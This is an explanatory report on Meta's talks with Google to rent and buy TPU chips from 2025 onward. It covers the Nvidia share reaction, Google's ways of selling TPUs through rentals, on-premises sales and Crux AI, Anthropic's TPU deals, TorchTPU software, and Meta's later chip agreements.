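# Meta's 2025 talks to rent and buy Google's TPU chips

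## What was reported in November 2025 and how markets reacted

On November 24, 2025, The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that Google was in talks to supply its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta would rent some through Google Cloud in 2026 and put others in its own data centers from 2027, at a cost of billions of dollars. Amir Efrati, Erin Woo and Anissa Gardizy wrote the article, headlined *Google Further Encroaches on Nvidia's Turf With New AI Chip Push*. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips Meta and most other AI developers use, fell as much as 7% the next morning but recovered more than half of the loss by the close. Neither Meta nor Google confirmed the talks at the time. By early December 2026, reporters were saying that Meta was close to two more TPU deals, each worth tens of billions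 of dollars.

### The chips and their software

Running an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this well because they perform many small calculations at the same time. Engineers originally developed them to draw images quickly, mainly in video games. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that AI companies use, with AMD a distant second. A TPU, by contrast, is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one kind of work. Google has used TPUs in its own data centers since 2015, and Broadcom, an American chip company, helps design them.

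Ironwood, the newest TPU in November 2025, shows how specialized these chips are. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia shares drop on report Meta may buy AI chips from Google* (2025), each chip has two TensorCores, which speed up matrix multiplication, and four SparseCores, which process embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, products or users inside a model. Google links up to 9,216 of these chips in one liquid-cooled cluster. This specialization makes TPUs less flexible. Hajdari's *Nvidia shares slip as AI accelerator race shifts interest to Google chips* points out that they do poorly at work outside machine learning. Ironwood can do both of the main jobs within machine learning, which are training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model for users).

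Software makes it hard to switch from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs. Programmers control the GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. More than 4 million developers rely on CUDA, and Nvidia's proprietary code is nearly two decades old, according to a Reuters story that Business Reporter ran as *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google's chips, The Information reports*. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework Meta created, which turns the models into instructions for the chip. On an Nvidia chip, those instructions go through CUDA. A company that moves to TPUs has to replace the CUDA layer and rewrite any code its engineers wrote directly for it.

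Google began renting TPUs to outside customers in 2018, keeping the chips in its own buildings and charging for time on them. Before the Meta story, Gardizy and Kruppa had reported in *Google Ramps Up AI Chip Competition with Nvidia* that Google was asking small cloud providers to host TPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it would use up to one million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Meta's case was different because it wanted the chips for its own use and on its own premises.

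### The reported terms and who stood behind them

The Information attributed its main claim, that Google was pitching TPUs to Meta and big financial institutions for use in their own data centers, to several people involved in the talks. Google's program for this was called TPU@Premises. The reported terms for Meta had fewer sources. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Google AI Chip Rivalry Escalates on Report of Meta Talks* (2025), which Advisor Perspectives (2025) reprinted at length, attributes them to one unidentified person familiar with the talks. Sun (2025), in *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Up to 7% on Report Signaling Google's Successful Comeback*, also cites a single source for the billions of dollars and the 2027 date, and describes that person as involved in the discussions. Someone in that position would know what the two sides had proposed, but whether they would agree was still undecided.

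Some Google Cloud leaders had suggested that selling TPUs this way could bring in as much as 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue. Durán (2025), in *Nvidia hit after report Meta may spend billions on Google AI chips*, notes that The Information got this from one unnamed person who had heard the remarks. The figure was an ambition within a sales organization, and Google never published it as a target or forecast.

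Meta declined to comment to Bloomberg. Google did not address the talks, and told Bloomberg only that demand for both its TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs was accelerating and that it would continue to support both. Reuters said it could not verify the report and got no immediate response from Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta or Nvidia. Nearly all of the many articles published the following day repeat The Information's report, so they add almost nothing to the evidence for the talks.

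Much about the proposed deal remained unclear. The reported "billions" could be a small or large part of Meta's chip budget. SiliconANGLE could not tell whether Meta would get Ironwood or its successor, which seemed more likely for a 2027 installation, or whether Google would deliver complete clusters or only chips for Meta to install in servers it had designed. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted that the sources did not specify whether Meta wanted TPUs for training or inference. The difference matters a good deal for Nvidia, because a company can move inference to a cheaper chip and still train every new model on GPUs.

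### Why Meta and Google would want a deal

Meta depended heavily on Nvidia. As evidence, Hajdari cites Meta's 2024 statement that it planned to acquire more than 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Supply was also tight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called cloud GPUs "sold out" in the quarterly results published on November 19, five days before the story (NVIDIA, 2025).

With its third-quarter results, Meta (2025) told investors that it needed meaningfully more computing capacity than it had expected three months earlier, and that it would both build capacity and contract with outside cloud providers. PPC Land reported that Meta had raised the low end of its forecast for 2025 capital spending, making the range $70 billion to $72 billion. Meta expected capital spending to grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025.

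Meta had already agreed in August 2025 to a six-year Google Cloud contract worth more than $10 billion. The Information broke that story too, but Reuters and CNBC had their own sources for it. In *Meta signs over US$10 billion cloud deal with Google, source says*, Ghosh and Christy (2025) cited a source who told Reuters that the contract covered servers, storage, networking and other services. In *Google scores six-year Meta cloud deal worth over $15 billion*, Novet and Vanian cited two sources for CNBC, one of whom said the contract was mainly about AI infrastructure. (The $15 billion in that headline is in Australian dollars.) Spread evenly over six years, $10 billion is about $1.7 billion a year, or about 1.4% of the $114 billion to $118 billion in total expenses that Meta forecast for 2025.

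Neither newsroom's sources mentioned TPUs in describing the August contract, so it can't be assumed to be a first TPU order. Google also buys many Nvidia chips and rents them out, and Gardizy and Kruppa name Meta among the customers for them. Under the contract, Meta would run AI work in the data centers of Google, its main rival in online advertising. Meta had made similar commitments to Amazon and Microsoft.

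A second supplier would also help Meta negotiate with Nvidia. Markus Wagner, who teaches data science and AI at Monash University, told Information Age that the prospective deal was less about toppling Nvidia soon than about "shifting future bargaining power". Once Meta can credibly move large workloads to Google's chips, Nvidia has to compete harder on price and energy use. On this argument, Meta gains something from the talks even if it buys few TPUs, which is also a reason to be cautious about leaks from them. Information Age cites an estimate by The Economist that TPUs cost between a half and a tenth as much as comparable Nvidia chips, a range too wide to help much in judging what Meta might save.

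Meta also had its own inference chip, MTIA. Meta had not said how TPUs would fit beside it, but SiliconANGLE guessed that the company might be scaling MTIA back, or might keep it for inference and use TPUs for training.

Google wanted a share of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were spending on data-center processors. As long as it only rented out TPUs, its own buildings and power supply limited how many customers it could serve. Customers who installed TPUs in their own data centers would supply both. But Reuters reported that renting out Nvidia's GPUs was a big source of revenue for Google's cloud unit, so Google had to be careful about competing with a supplier it still needed. That may be why its spokesperson was so even-handed about TPUs and GPUs.

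### Share prices on November 25

Investors first reacted in after-hours trading in New York on Monday evening. *Investing.com*'s early story, *Meta, Google discuss TPU deal as Google targets Nvidia’s lead, Information says*, reported that Alphabet had risen 2.1% and Nvidia had fallen 1.8%. On Tuesday in Asia, shares of IsuPetasys, a South Korean company that supplies Alphabet with circuit boards, jumped 18%.

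Tuesday's headlines gave quite different figures for Nvidia's fall because their writers checked the price at different times. Smith wrote *Why Nvidia Stock Just Crashed* (2025) before 11 a.m., and Noonan wrote *Nvidia Stock Drops on Rumored Google-Meta Chip Deal. Should Investors Be Worried?* (2025) in mid-afternoon. Durán gives the lowest prices of the morning. The financial news service Briefing.com covered the whole session, including the closing prices, in its *Stock Market Update* (2025).

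| November 25, New York time | Nvidia | Alphabet | AMD | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open | −3.2% | over +4% | – | Business Reporter |
| 10:05 a.m. | −5.5% | +2.3% | −8.5% | *Stock Market Update* |
| 10:35 a.m. | −6.1% | – | – | Smith |
| Lowest point | −7.1% | – | −9.7% | Durán |
| 11:35 a.m. | −5.4% | +1.0% | – | *Stock Market Update* |
| 2:30 p.m. | −4.3% | – | – | Noonan |
| Close | −2.6% | +1.6% | −4.1% | *Stock Market Update* |

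Broadcom closed up 1.9%, according to SiliconANGLE, and Meta gained 3.8%, more than Alphabet or Broadcom. Wednesday afternoon's *Stock Market Update* reported that, with an hour of trading left, Nvidia had recovered about half of Tuesday's loss and AMD nearly all of its own.

NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, lists 24.3 billion shares outstanding, so the company was worth about $4.44 trillion at Monday's closing price of $182.55. The shares fell $4.73 on Tuesday, which cut that value by about $115 billion, the same figure Sun gives. At the day's low of $169.55, the loss was roughly $316 billion.

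If Meta had agreed to spend $10 billion on TPUs, a figure chosen only for illustration, and all of that money would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, Nvidia would have missed about $7.3 billion in gross profit, before other costs and tax, based on its 73.4% gross margin that quarter. Its loss in market value at the close was almost sixteen times as much. A single customer's order cannot account for that loss unless the order was far bigger than anyone had reported. Investors may have feared that other large buyers would follow Meta, or that Nvidia would have to cut its prices to keep them.

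Google had also released Gemini 3, an AI model that won very good reviews, on November 18. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google’s revenge*, attributed Tuesday's fall in Nvidia's shares to the success of Gemini 3 and did not mention the talks with Meta. Share prices give this explanation some support. Alphabet had risen 6% on Monday, before the first trading that anyone linked to The Information's story, and by Tuesday noon it was up 11% over five days. Nvidia's shares had already fallen over the previous month. Some investors were worried about an AI bubble, and Michael Burry, famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, was publicly attacking Nvidia's accounting.

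The timing still suggests that the talks triggered the drop. Gemini 3 had already been out for a week, and Nvidia's shares fell within hours of the story. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 0.9% that Tuesday, so Nvidia did about 3.5 percentage points worse than the index. The two pieces of news probably combined to push the shares down. Google had trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, which showed that the chips were good enough for a leading model, and then investors learned that one of Nvidia's biggest customers might buy them. No one can work out from one day's prices how much of the $115 billion drop each caused.

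AMD's fall is harder to explain, since most of the money in Meta's reported plan would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Perhaps investors had seen AMD as the natural second supplier for companies that wanted to depend less on Nvidia, and now saw Google taking that place. Lichtenberg's explanation is that AMD's fortunes were closely tied to those of OpenAI, the Google rival that Gemini 3 threatened most directly. AMD's shares had dropped more than 23% in a month.

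Some analysts thought the argument premature. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein, quoted by Sun, wrote that the size of the market mattered more at this stage than the split between GPUs and TPUs: "If it's big, both GPU and ASIC should thrive." Wednesday's rebound is consistent with that view, but one-day price moves in either direction are weak evidence.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia, which seldom responds to competitors in public, answered on X on Tuesday. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia is so spooked by Google’s sudden AI comeback*, quotes the post. Nvidia said it was "delighted by Google's success" and that it still supplied Google. It claimed to be "a generation ahead of the industry" and to offer the only platform that runs every AI model wherever people do computing. It also promised "greater performance, versatility, and fungibility" than ASICs, the class of chip that includes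 TPUs. Fungibility here means that an owner can switch a GPU between jobs or customers without much loss.

The claim to versatility is the strongest of these, because GPUs are designed as general processors and TPUs are not. The claim to be a generation ahead is more doubtful as an argument against buying TPUs. Brian Kersmanc, a portfolio manager at the investment firm GQG Partners who was pessimistic about Nvidia, had told Roytburg a few days earlier that Google, arguably the most successful AI company at the time, had not used GPUs to train its latest model. Versatility also matters more to some buyers than to others. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers needs hardware that can run whatever software they bring. Meta writes most of its own models and knows in advance what it will run, so it could give up some flexibility if TPUs were cheap enough.

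## How Google sells TPUs outside its own data centers

Meta reportedly planned to rent TPUs and to install them in its own data centers. Google now also supplies TPUs to other cloud companies, which rent them to their own customers. One of these companies is Crux AI, which Google and the investment firm Blackstone set up in 2026. These three arrangements differ in who pays for the chips and the building, and therefore in who loses money if demand for AI computing falls.

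| | Rental in Google Cloud | Sale to the customer | Crux AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Google | The customer | Probably Crux AI |
| Building and power | Google | The customer or its landlord | Crux AI or its landlords |
| Who loses if demand falls | Google, once contracts run out | The customer, unless it can return the chips | Its owners (mainly Blackstone) and lenders, with Google due to guarantee some obligations |
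| How Google earns money | Fees for use, or subscriptions | A price on delivery, then support fees | A supply contract and a minority stake |

### Renting chips or buying them

Renting requires the least work from the customer because Google buys the chips, arranges the power supply and runs the building. The customer pays for the computing it uses or subscribes for a fixed term. Google must spend the money years before earning it back, and it needs enough power. Patel, Xie and Nishball of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *TPUv7* (2025) that power was the main limit on how fast Google could install TPUs. They blame Google's contracting process more than any physical shortage of power. Google signs a master agreement with each new data-center supplier, and this could take up to three years from first discussions to signature.

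A customer that installs TPUs in its own data center solves that problem for Google. According to The Information, Google stressed security and compliance when it pitched TPU@Premises to banks and trading firms, which could use TPUs without sending sensitive data to an outside cloud. In its quarterly filing for April to June, Alphabet (2026) said it had signed "a limited number of agreements" with customers who "require or provide on-premises infrastructure for specialized, high-scale workloads". The word "provide" suggests that some of these buyers host the chips for someone else, unlike the banks in the original pitch, which would use the chips themselves.

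These customers buy a complete system. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October 2026 that it includes hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Google also sells installation, support and extended warranties. Alphabet books most of the hardware and software revenue when the customer takes control of the equipment and spreads the rest over the period of service.

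Google can still bear some of the risk after a sale. Contracts may include options that Alphabet treats as rights of return, and it subtracts expected returns from its reported revenue. Google also has to build systems before it delivers them, so it now holds TPU inventory that could lose value if a buyer withdrew or a newer chip came out.

### Neoclouds, Crux AI and Oracle

Neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, are obvious customers for Google because they know how to find sites and fill them quickly, but many have ties to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues list several that Nvidia has invested in, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda, and argue that this gives them a strong reason not to install anyone else's chips. In late 2025 that left TPU hosting mostly to Fluidstack, a smaller neocloud, and to former cryptocurrency miners, who already had large electricity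 connections.

Google then helped create a new neocloud, now called Crux AI, which will rent out TPUs as a service. Blackstone announced the joint venture in May 2026, with a target of 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027, according to StorageNewsletter's *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (2026). Blackstone is initially investing $5 billion of equity and owns the majority. Borrowing brings the total to about $25 billion, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*. That implies roughly four dollars of debt for each dollar of Blackstone's equity. Google supplies the TPUs, software and services, according to eWeek's *Google, Blackstone Plan $5B TPU Cloud Venture for AI Compute*. Meta has since leased capacity from Crux AI.

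*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to but Alphabet has not yet earned, includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. Google also owns a minority stake in Crux AI and has promised $10 billion of future guarantees for it. The contract is therefore weaker evidence of demand for TPUs than an order from an unrelated buyer. It is still some evidence, because Blackstone and the lenders are risking their own money on Crux AI finding customers.

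Oracle, a much larger cloud company, is due to offer TPUs from 2027. In October, Kurian named Oracle and Crux AI as examples of other providers through which Google was making the chips available. Oracle already sells cloud computing to many large businesses, so Google could reach customers who would not have considered moving to Google Cloud.

### Google's guarantees to data-center operators

Neoclouds have trouble renting buildings because their chips wear out or become obsolete long before their leases end. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster is useful for four to five years. A large data-center lease usually runs for 15 years or more, and the investment in the building takes about eight years to pay back. A lender has to judge whether a young company like Fluidstack will still be paying rent in year eight.

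Google offers a backstop, a promise to cover the lease payments if the tenant can't, so the developer can borrow on the strength of Alphabet's credit. Alphabet says these agreements have up to 15 years left, and its maximum exposure shrinks as the tenant pays. If the tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space. In some cases it can also end the guarantee early with a termination payment, part of which it may recover in cash or shares from the other parties.

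Alphabet separately guarantees payments for power equipment that takes a long time to deliver, which its energy suppliers have to order well in advance. Both kinds of guarantee grew quickly in 2026:

| Most that Alphabet could have to pay | End of 2025 | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center backstops | $16.9 billion | $43.8 billion | $48.0 billion |
| Power-equipment guarantees | $5.7 billion | $7.6 billion | $22.8 billion |

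The June figures and the 2025 backstops come from Alphabet's second-quarter filing, and the 2025 power figure comes from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts. Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, took the September figures from the third-quarter filing. By then Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion of backstops that it had not yet signed, including the $10 billion for Crux AI. All these commitments totaled $98.5 billion.

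Alphabet expects to pay far less than that. In June it valued its liability on the signed backstops at $815 million, or about 1.9% of the maximum. The weakness of this estimate is that the tenants are all in the same business, so they would be most likely to default in a general AI slump, when Google would also have the most trouble finding a use for the buildings.

The $48 billion is mostly other companies' rent, so it doesn't measure TPU sales either. Sean notes that Alphabet doesn't name the developers or the tenants. Some of these buildings certainly house TPUs, but the total doesn't show how many.

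### Anthropic's purchases and rentals

Anthropic, which also uses Nvidia's and Amazon's chips, gets TPUs in nearly all of these ways. Its October 2025 agreement for up to one million TPUs was due to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* gives a value of tens of billions of dollars, but that covers Google Cloud technologies in general, not just the chips.

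Patel and colleagues give a breakdown that neither company had published. They say Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks for about $10 billion and renting the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. They estimate the rental contract at $42 billion, which would explain most of the $49 billion increase in Google Cloud's backlog that quarter. SemiAnalysis, which sells this kind of research and promotes its record in the article, says it told clients in early September, a month before the announcement, that Anthropic would take at least a million TPUs.

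On these figures Anthropic pays about $25,000 for each chip it buys and $70,000 for each chip it rents. The rental price also covers the building, electricity and operation for the length of the contract, so the higher price doesn't make renting a bad deal. Anthropic pays for these separately for the chips it owns. Fluidstack installs, tests and maintains the owned chips, while two former cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, provide the data centers. Google's backstop covers Fluidstack's rent.

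In the first part of the deal, Broadcom, not Google, sells the racks directly to Anthropic. The $10 billion would then be Broadcom's revenue, and whatever Google earned from it would appear as a smaller amount elsewhere in Alphabet's accounts. Anyone who adds up TPU sales from Alphabet's reports alone will miss most of that money.

In April 2026, Anthropic signed another agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Broadcom disclosed in a securities filing that it will supply about 3.5 gigawatts, in addition to the 1 gigawatt due in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Broadcom separately committed to designing and supplying future TPUs for Google through 2031.

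Anthropic may not own all of these chips. *Anthropic's S-1*, an article on the investment site Augment, describes reports of a roughly $36 billion debt deal arranged by the investment firms Blackstone and Apollo. A company created for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would cover some of the senior lenders' loss if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed.

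Adding the $36 billion to the other sums could double-count spending, because the vehicle might be paying for chips that Anthropic had already agreed to take. Augment says the debt is intended to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, so Anthropic would owe years of lease payments without reporting the $36 billion as its own borrowing.

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, turned to TPUs later. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues listed it as a possible customer that had not yet deployed any. In October 2026 it was reportedly planning to buy some, but that plan was much less definite than Anthropic's signed agreements.

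### Running PyTorch code on TPUs

All of these customers need software that works well on the chips. Google's researchers mostly write their models in JAX, a framework Google developed, and a Google compiler called XLA turns that code into instructions for the TPU. Most other developers use PyTorch, which normally runs in "eager" mode. It carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a developer can stop at any line and inspect the numbers. But XLA works best when it can analyze a large part of the program at once and schedule the work in advance.

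Google's older software for running PyTorch on TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, required every chip in a cluster to run exactly the same program. PyTorch code often breaks that rule in small ways. For example, one process may do extra work to keep a log. Developers had to find and remove such differences before the code would run properly on TPUs.

TorchTPU is Google's replacement. In *TorchTPU* (2026), Basile, Ko and colleagues say that a developer should be able to take an existing PyTorch program, change the device to "tpu" and train a model without altering its main logic. TorchTPU tolerates small differences between processes. It also has three eager modes:

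- Debug Eager runs one operation at a time and waits for each to finish. This is slow, but it helps a developer find the operation that caused an error.
- Strict Eager also sends operations one at a time, but the main processor doesn't wait for the TPU, so both can work at once. This is closest to how PyTorch normally behaves.
- Fused Eager combines successive operations into larger blocks before sending them. The TPU then spends more time multiplying matrices and less time moving data in and out of memory.

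Google found that Fused Eager was 50% to more than 100% faster than Strict Eager. Both modes run on TPUs, so a buyer can't use this result to compare TorchTPU with PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU.

For the best speed, developers can have TorchTPU compile the whole model with `torch.compile`, a standard PyTorch command. A PyTorch tool called Torch Dynamo first records the model's operations as a graph. TorchTPU translates the graph into StableHLO, a format XLA can read, and XLA produces the program for the TPU. XLA can have chips exchange data while they calculate, which saves a lot of time when thousands of chips train one model.

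Getting a model to run on TPUs is easier than getting it to run fast. Many PyTorch models split their attention layers, which relate the words in a text to each other, into pieces 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs are most efficient with widths of 128 or 256. Inputs of varying length can also force XLA to recompile the program, a problem Google was still working on in April 2026. Developers can rewrite their CUDA code in JAX or in Pallas, Google's language for low-level TPU code.

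Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working closely with Meta on TorchTPU. Meta's engineers wrote much of the PyTorch software that TorchTPU depends on, including Torch Dynamo, and Meta would benefit directly if its models ran well on TPUs. It is less clear how much of the new code Meta wrote. Basile and colleagues, who all work at Google, don't mention Meta's contribution.

As of April 2026, Google had not released TorchTPU in a public code repository, but it planned to do so later that year, with full documentation. In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google's software had "native support" for PyTorch as well as JAX.

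Anthropic could manage without TorchTPU because, as Patel and colleagues point out, it employs former Google compiler specialists who can write their own low-level code for TPUs. A bank with a small AI team probably can't write such code, so TorchTPU may matter most to the customers Google first had in mind for TPU@Premises.

### Alphabet's reported TPU sales

Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026. Google Cloud's revenue that quarter, which included the first TPU system sales, rose 82% from a year earlier to $24.8 billion. Alphabet didn't say how much those sales were worth, but said that in 2027 it would book the "significant majority" of revenue from the agreements it had signed.

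Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on the earnings call that Google Cloud's growth had "accelerated meaningfully" even without the TPU systems (Alphabet, 2026). Growth in the first quarter had been 63%, so for growth to accelerate at all, the rest of Google Cloud must have brought in more than $22.3 billion in the second quarter. That leaves less than about $2.5 billion for TPU systems, and probably much less, since Ashkenazi called the acceleration meaningful.

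In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion and its operating income roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Haranas reports that Kurian called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth but again gave no amount. Kurian said the cloud platform accounted for the "vast majority" of revenue and that growth without TPU systems was "very, very strong".

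Those phrases could describe quite different sums. TPU systems would have brought in about $3.1 billion if the rest of Google Cloud had grown 82%, the second quarter's overall rate, but only about $1.1 billion if it had grown 95%.

Kurian also claimed at a Goldman Sachs conference that Alphabet's business of selling AI chips was twice as large as a cloud rival's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. The comparison is hard to use without knowing the size of the rival's business or whether both companies count rentals.

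Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* notes that Google Cloud's $514 billion backlog in June included TPU system sales, but that most of it came from ordinary cloud agreements. Those agreements can involve renting TPUs, renting Nvidia's GPUs or neither. Kurian said in October that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, but he was counting companies that start by renting the chips in Google Cloud, so this is not the number that have bought systems. The Crux AI contract's published value of $16.8 billion is about 3% of the $567.7 billion backlog that Alphabet reported for the end of September.

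## What Meta has signed since the talks

Meta reportedly agreed in February 2026 to rent TPUs from Google, and by December it was close to renting many more. The 2025 talks also covered buying TPUs for Meta's own data centers, but no purchase has been confirmed. Meta also announced large orders from Nvidia and AMD in 2026, so it has been adding TPUs rather than replacing its GPUs with them.

| 2026 | Supplier | What Meta gets | Status |
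|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | Nvidia | "Millions" of chips | Announced |
| February 24 | AMD | 6 gigawatts of GPUs and a warrant for up to about 10% of AMD | Announced |
| February 26 | Google Cloud | TPU rental over several years, worth billions of dollars | Reported by unnamed sources as signed |
| October 27 | Nvidia and AMD | More chips, and $4 billion for Meta shares | Announced |
| December 2 | Crux AI | About 375 megawatts of TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars | Reported by unnamed sources as close |
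| December 2 | Google Cloud | More TPU capacity, possibly also worth tens of billions | Reported by unnamed sources as close |

### Three deals in ten days

The Nvidia deal came first. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) describes it as a multibillion-dollar purchase of Vera Rubin GPUs, which Nvidia planned to release later that year.

A week later Meta agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, measured by the electricity the chips will draw. AMD also gave Meta a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares at a set price, which Meta can use only if the partnership reaches agreed milestones. If AMD's shares rise, the warrant will offset part of what Meta spends on the chips, so Meta has a financial reason to make the partnership work.

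Two days after that, The Information reported the TPU rental. Its unnamed sources said Meta would use the chips both to train and to run its next large language models, a point the 2025 reports had left open. If the sources were right, Nvidia could lose some of Meta's training work.

The same sources said Meta was still discussing a separate purchase of "millions" of TPUs for its own data centers but had not reached an agreement. Patel and colleagues' estimates for Anthropic imply a price of about $25,000 per TPU, so even two million chips would cost about $50 billion. The first reports in 2025 had mentioned only "billions" of dollars. Either the planned purchase had grown a lot since then, or "millions" was an upper limit that Meta might never reach.

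Some later articles date Meta's TPU rental to April 2026, which makes it look like a second contract. Faisal (2026) writes in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* that Meta signed a multibillion-dollar deal in April and that Bloomberg reported it at the time. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), instead gives April as the date of a report that Meta had already signed such a deal. On that reading, the signing could have been in February.

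The two contracts are probably the same one. Both accounts summarize one Bloomberg story, and both match the deal The Information described in February, a multiyear rental through Google Cloud worth billions of dollars. They also mention only one earlier TPU rental, although Bloomberg may have left out a contract that another newsroom had reported first. Neither Meta nor Google has published the contract, so the match isn't certain, but counting the two separately would probably overstate Meta's TPU spending.

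### TPUs in production at Meta

Google released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) calls it a collaboration between Google and Meta and says Google started the project with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025. The talks became public months later.

Jana van Greunen, who directs PyTorch engineering at Meta, said the company has to run large models, advertising and recommendation systems on several kinds of hardware, according to *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 智东西. She said TorchTPU let Meta put its PyTorch workloads on TPUs and report back directly to the engineers. Advertising and recommendation models rely heavily on embeddings, which Ironwood's SparseCores process, so TPUs may suit Meta's main business as well as its language models.

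Meta's language models may need more adjustment to run fast on TPUs, but early results are encouraging. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) tested Muse Spark Open, a Meta model designed with GPUs in mind, and found that it had competitive performance per dollar on Ironwood. RadixArk, the company behind the inference engine SGLang, submitted that result.

On October 22, Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that TPUs were serving AI "in production at Meta" through a new version of SGLang, citing Google's developer blog. SGLang is an inference engine, the program that takes in users' requests and schedules them on the chips. "In production" means the chips were handling real work and not just tests.

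The headline goes further than that sentence, since a company can use chips in production while renting them in someone else's data center. Simpson writes that some of Google Cloud's largest customers use TorchTPU in production, but doesn't name them or say where their chips are. According to the headline, Google was also selling TPUs to outside customers for the first time, although Alphabet had delivered its first systems to customers' data centers months earlier. The headline is weak evidence that Meta has TPUs on its own premises. Meta was already reported to be renting TPUs, so the simplest explanation is that these were rented chips in Google's data centers.

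### Nvidia and AMD buy Meta shares

On October 27, Meta announced that its GPU suppliers would invest in it, with Nvidia buying $3 billion of its shares and AMD $1 billion. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* that the purchases were part of a sale of up to $95 billion in stock to pay for AI infrastructure. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, was also investing. Meta had said that the three companies would invest $5 billion in total, which leaves $1 billion for Broadcom.

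Both GPU makers also extended their chip deals:

- Meta will use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera processors, along with its networking equipment. Nvidia will help Meta make its Muse models faster and cheaper to run.
- Meta has adopted AMD's Helios rack, which holds 72 GPUs.

Meta can spend the $3 billion Nvidia pays for the shares on Nvidia's chips, but that is only about 3% of the planned sale. Nvidia's technical help may matter more, because moving the Muse models to TPUs will save Meta less if Nvidia's engineers tune them for Rubin GPUs. The terms that Deutscher lists don't stop Meta from using other suppliers' chips, and five weeks later reporters learned that Meta was close to two more TPU deals.

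### The leases reported in December

Bloomberg reported on December 2, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta was near an agreement to lease about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, the cloud company backed by Blackstone and Google. Those people expected the lease to be worth tens of billions of dollars and said Meta was also close to a separate deal with Google Cloud that could be worth as much. Meta had signed neither deal as of that report, and according to Faisal, the terms of both were still under negotiation and could change. Meta, Google and Blackstone declined to comment, and Crux AI didn't reply.

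Faisal says the Crux AI lease lasts five years. 财联社 mentions a five-year TPU lease just after describing the Google Cloud deal, so the five-year term may apply to that contract instead, or to both.

The 375 megawatts would be 75% of the 500 megawatts of TPUs that Crux AI plans to rent out in 2027. The reported value is also plausible. Anthropic's one million TPUs need well over a gigawatt, so 375 megawatts would power fewer than 375,000 similar chips. Patel and colleagues' estimates imply a price of $70,000 for each chip Anthropic rents. At that price, the lease would cost at most about $26 billion. This is a rough check, since Crux AI may install a newer TPU and the two contracts may differ in length.

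A lease signed by Meta would be much better evidence of demand for TPUs than Crux AI's contract with Google, because Meta owns no part of Crux AI. But Crux AI would pay Google for at least some of the chips Meta rents, so adding the value of Meta's lease to Alphabet's backlog would count some of the same money twice.

Crux AI would also depend heavily on Meta, and would need to find new customers for most of its chips if Meta left when the lease ended. It has asked its banks to raise its loan from $22 billion to $29 billion to buy more TPUs, saying that demand is higher than it expected. The larger loan would be almost six times Blackstone's $5 billion of equity, though a long lease to a company as large as Meta would reassure the banks.

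### No confirmed purchase

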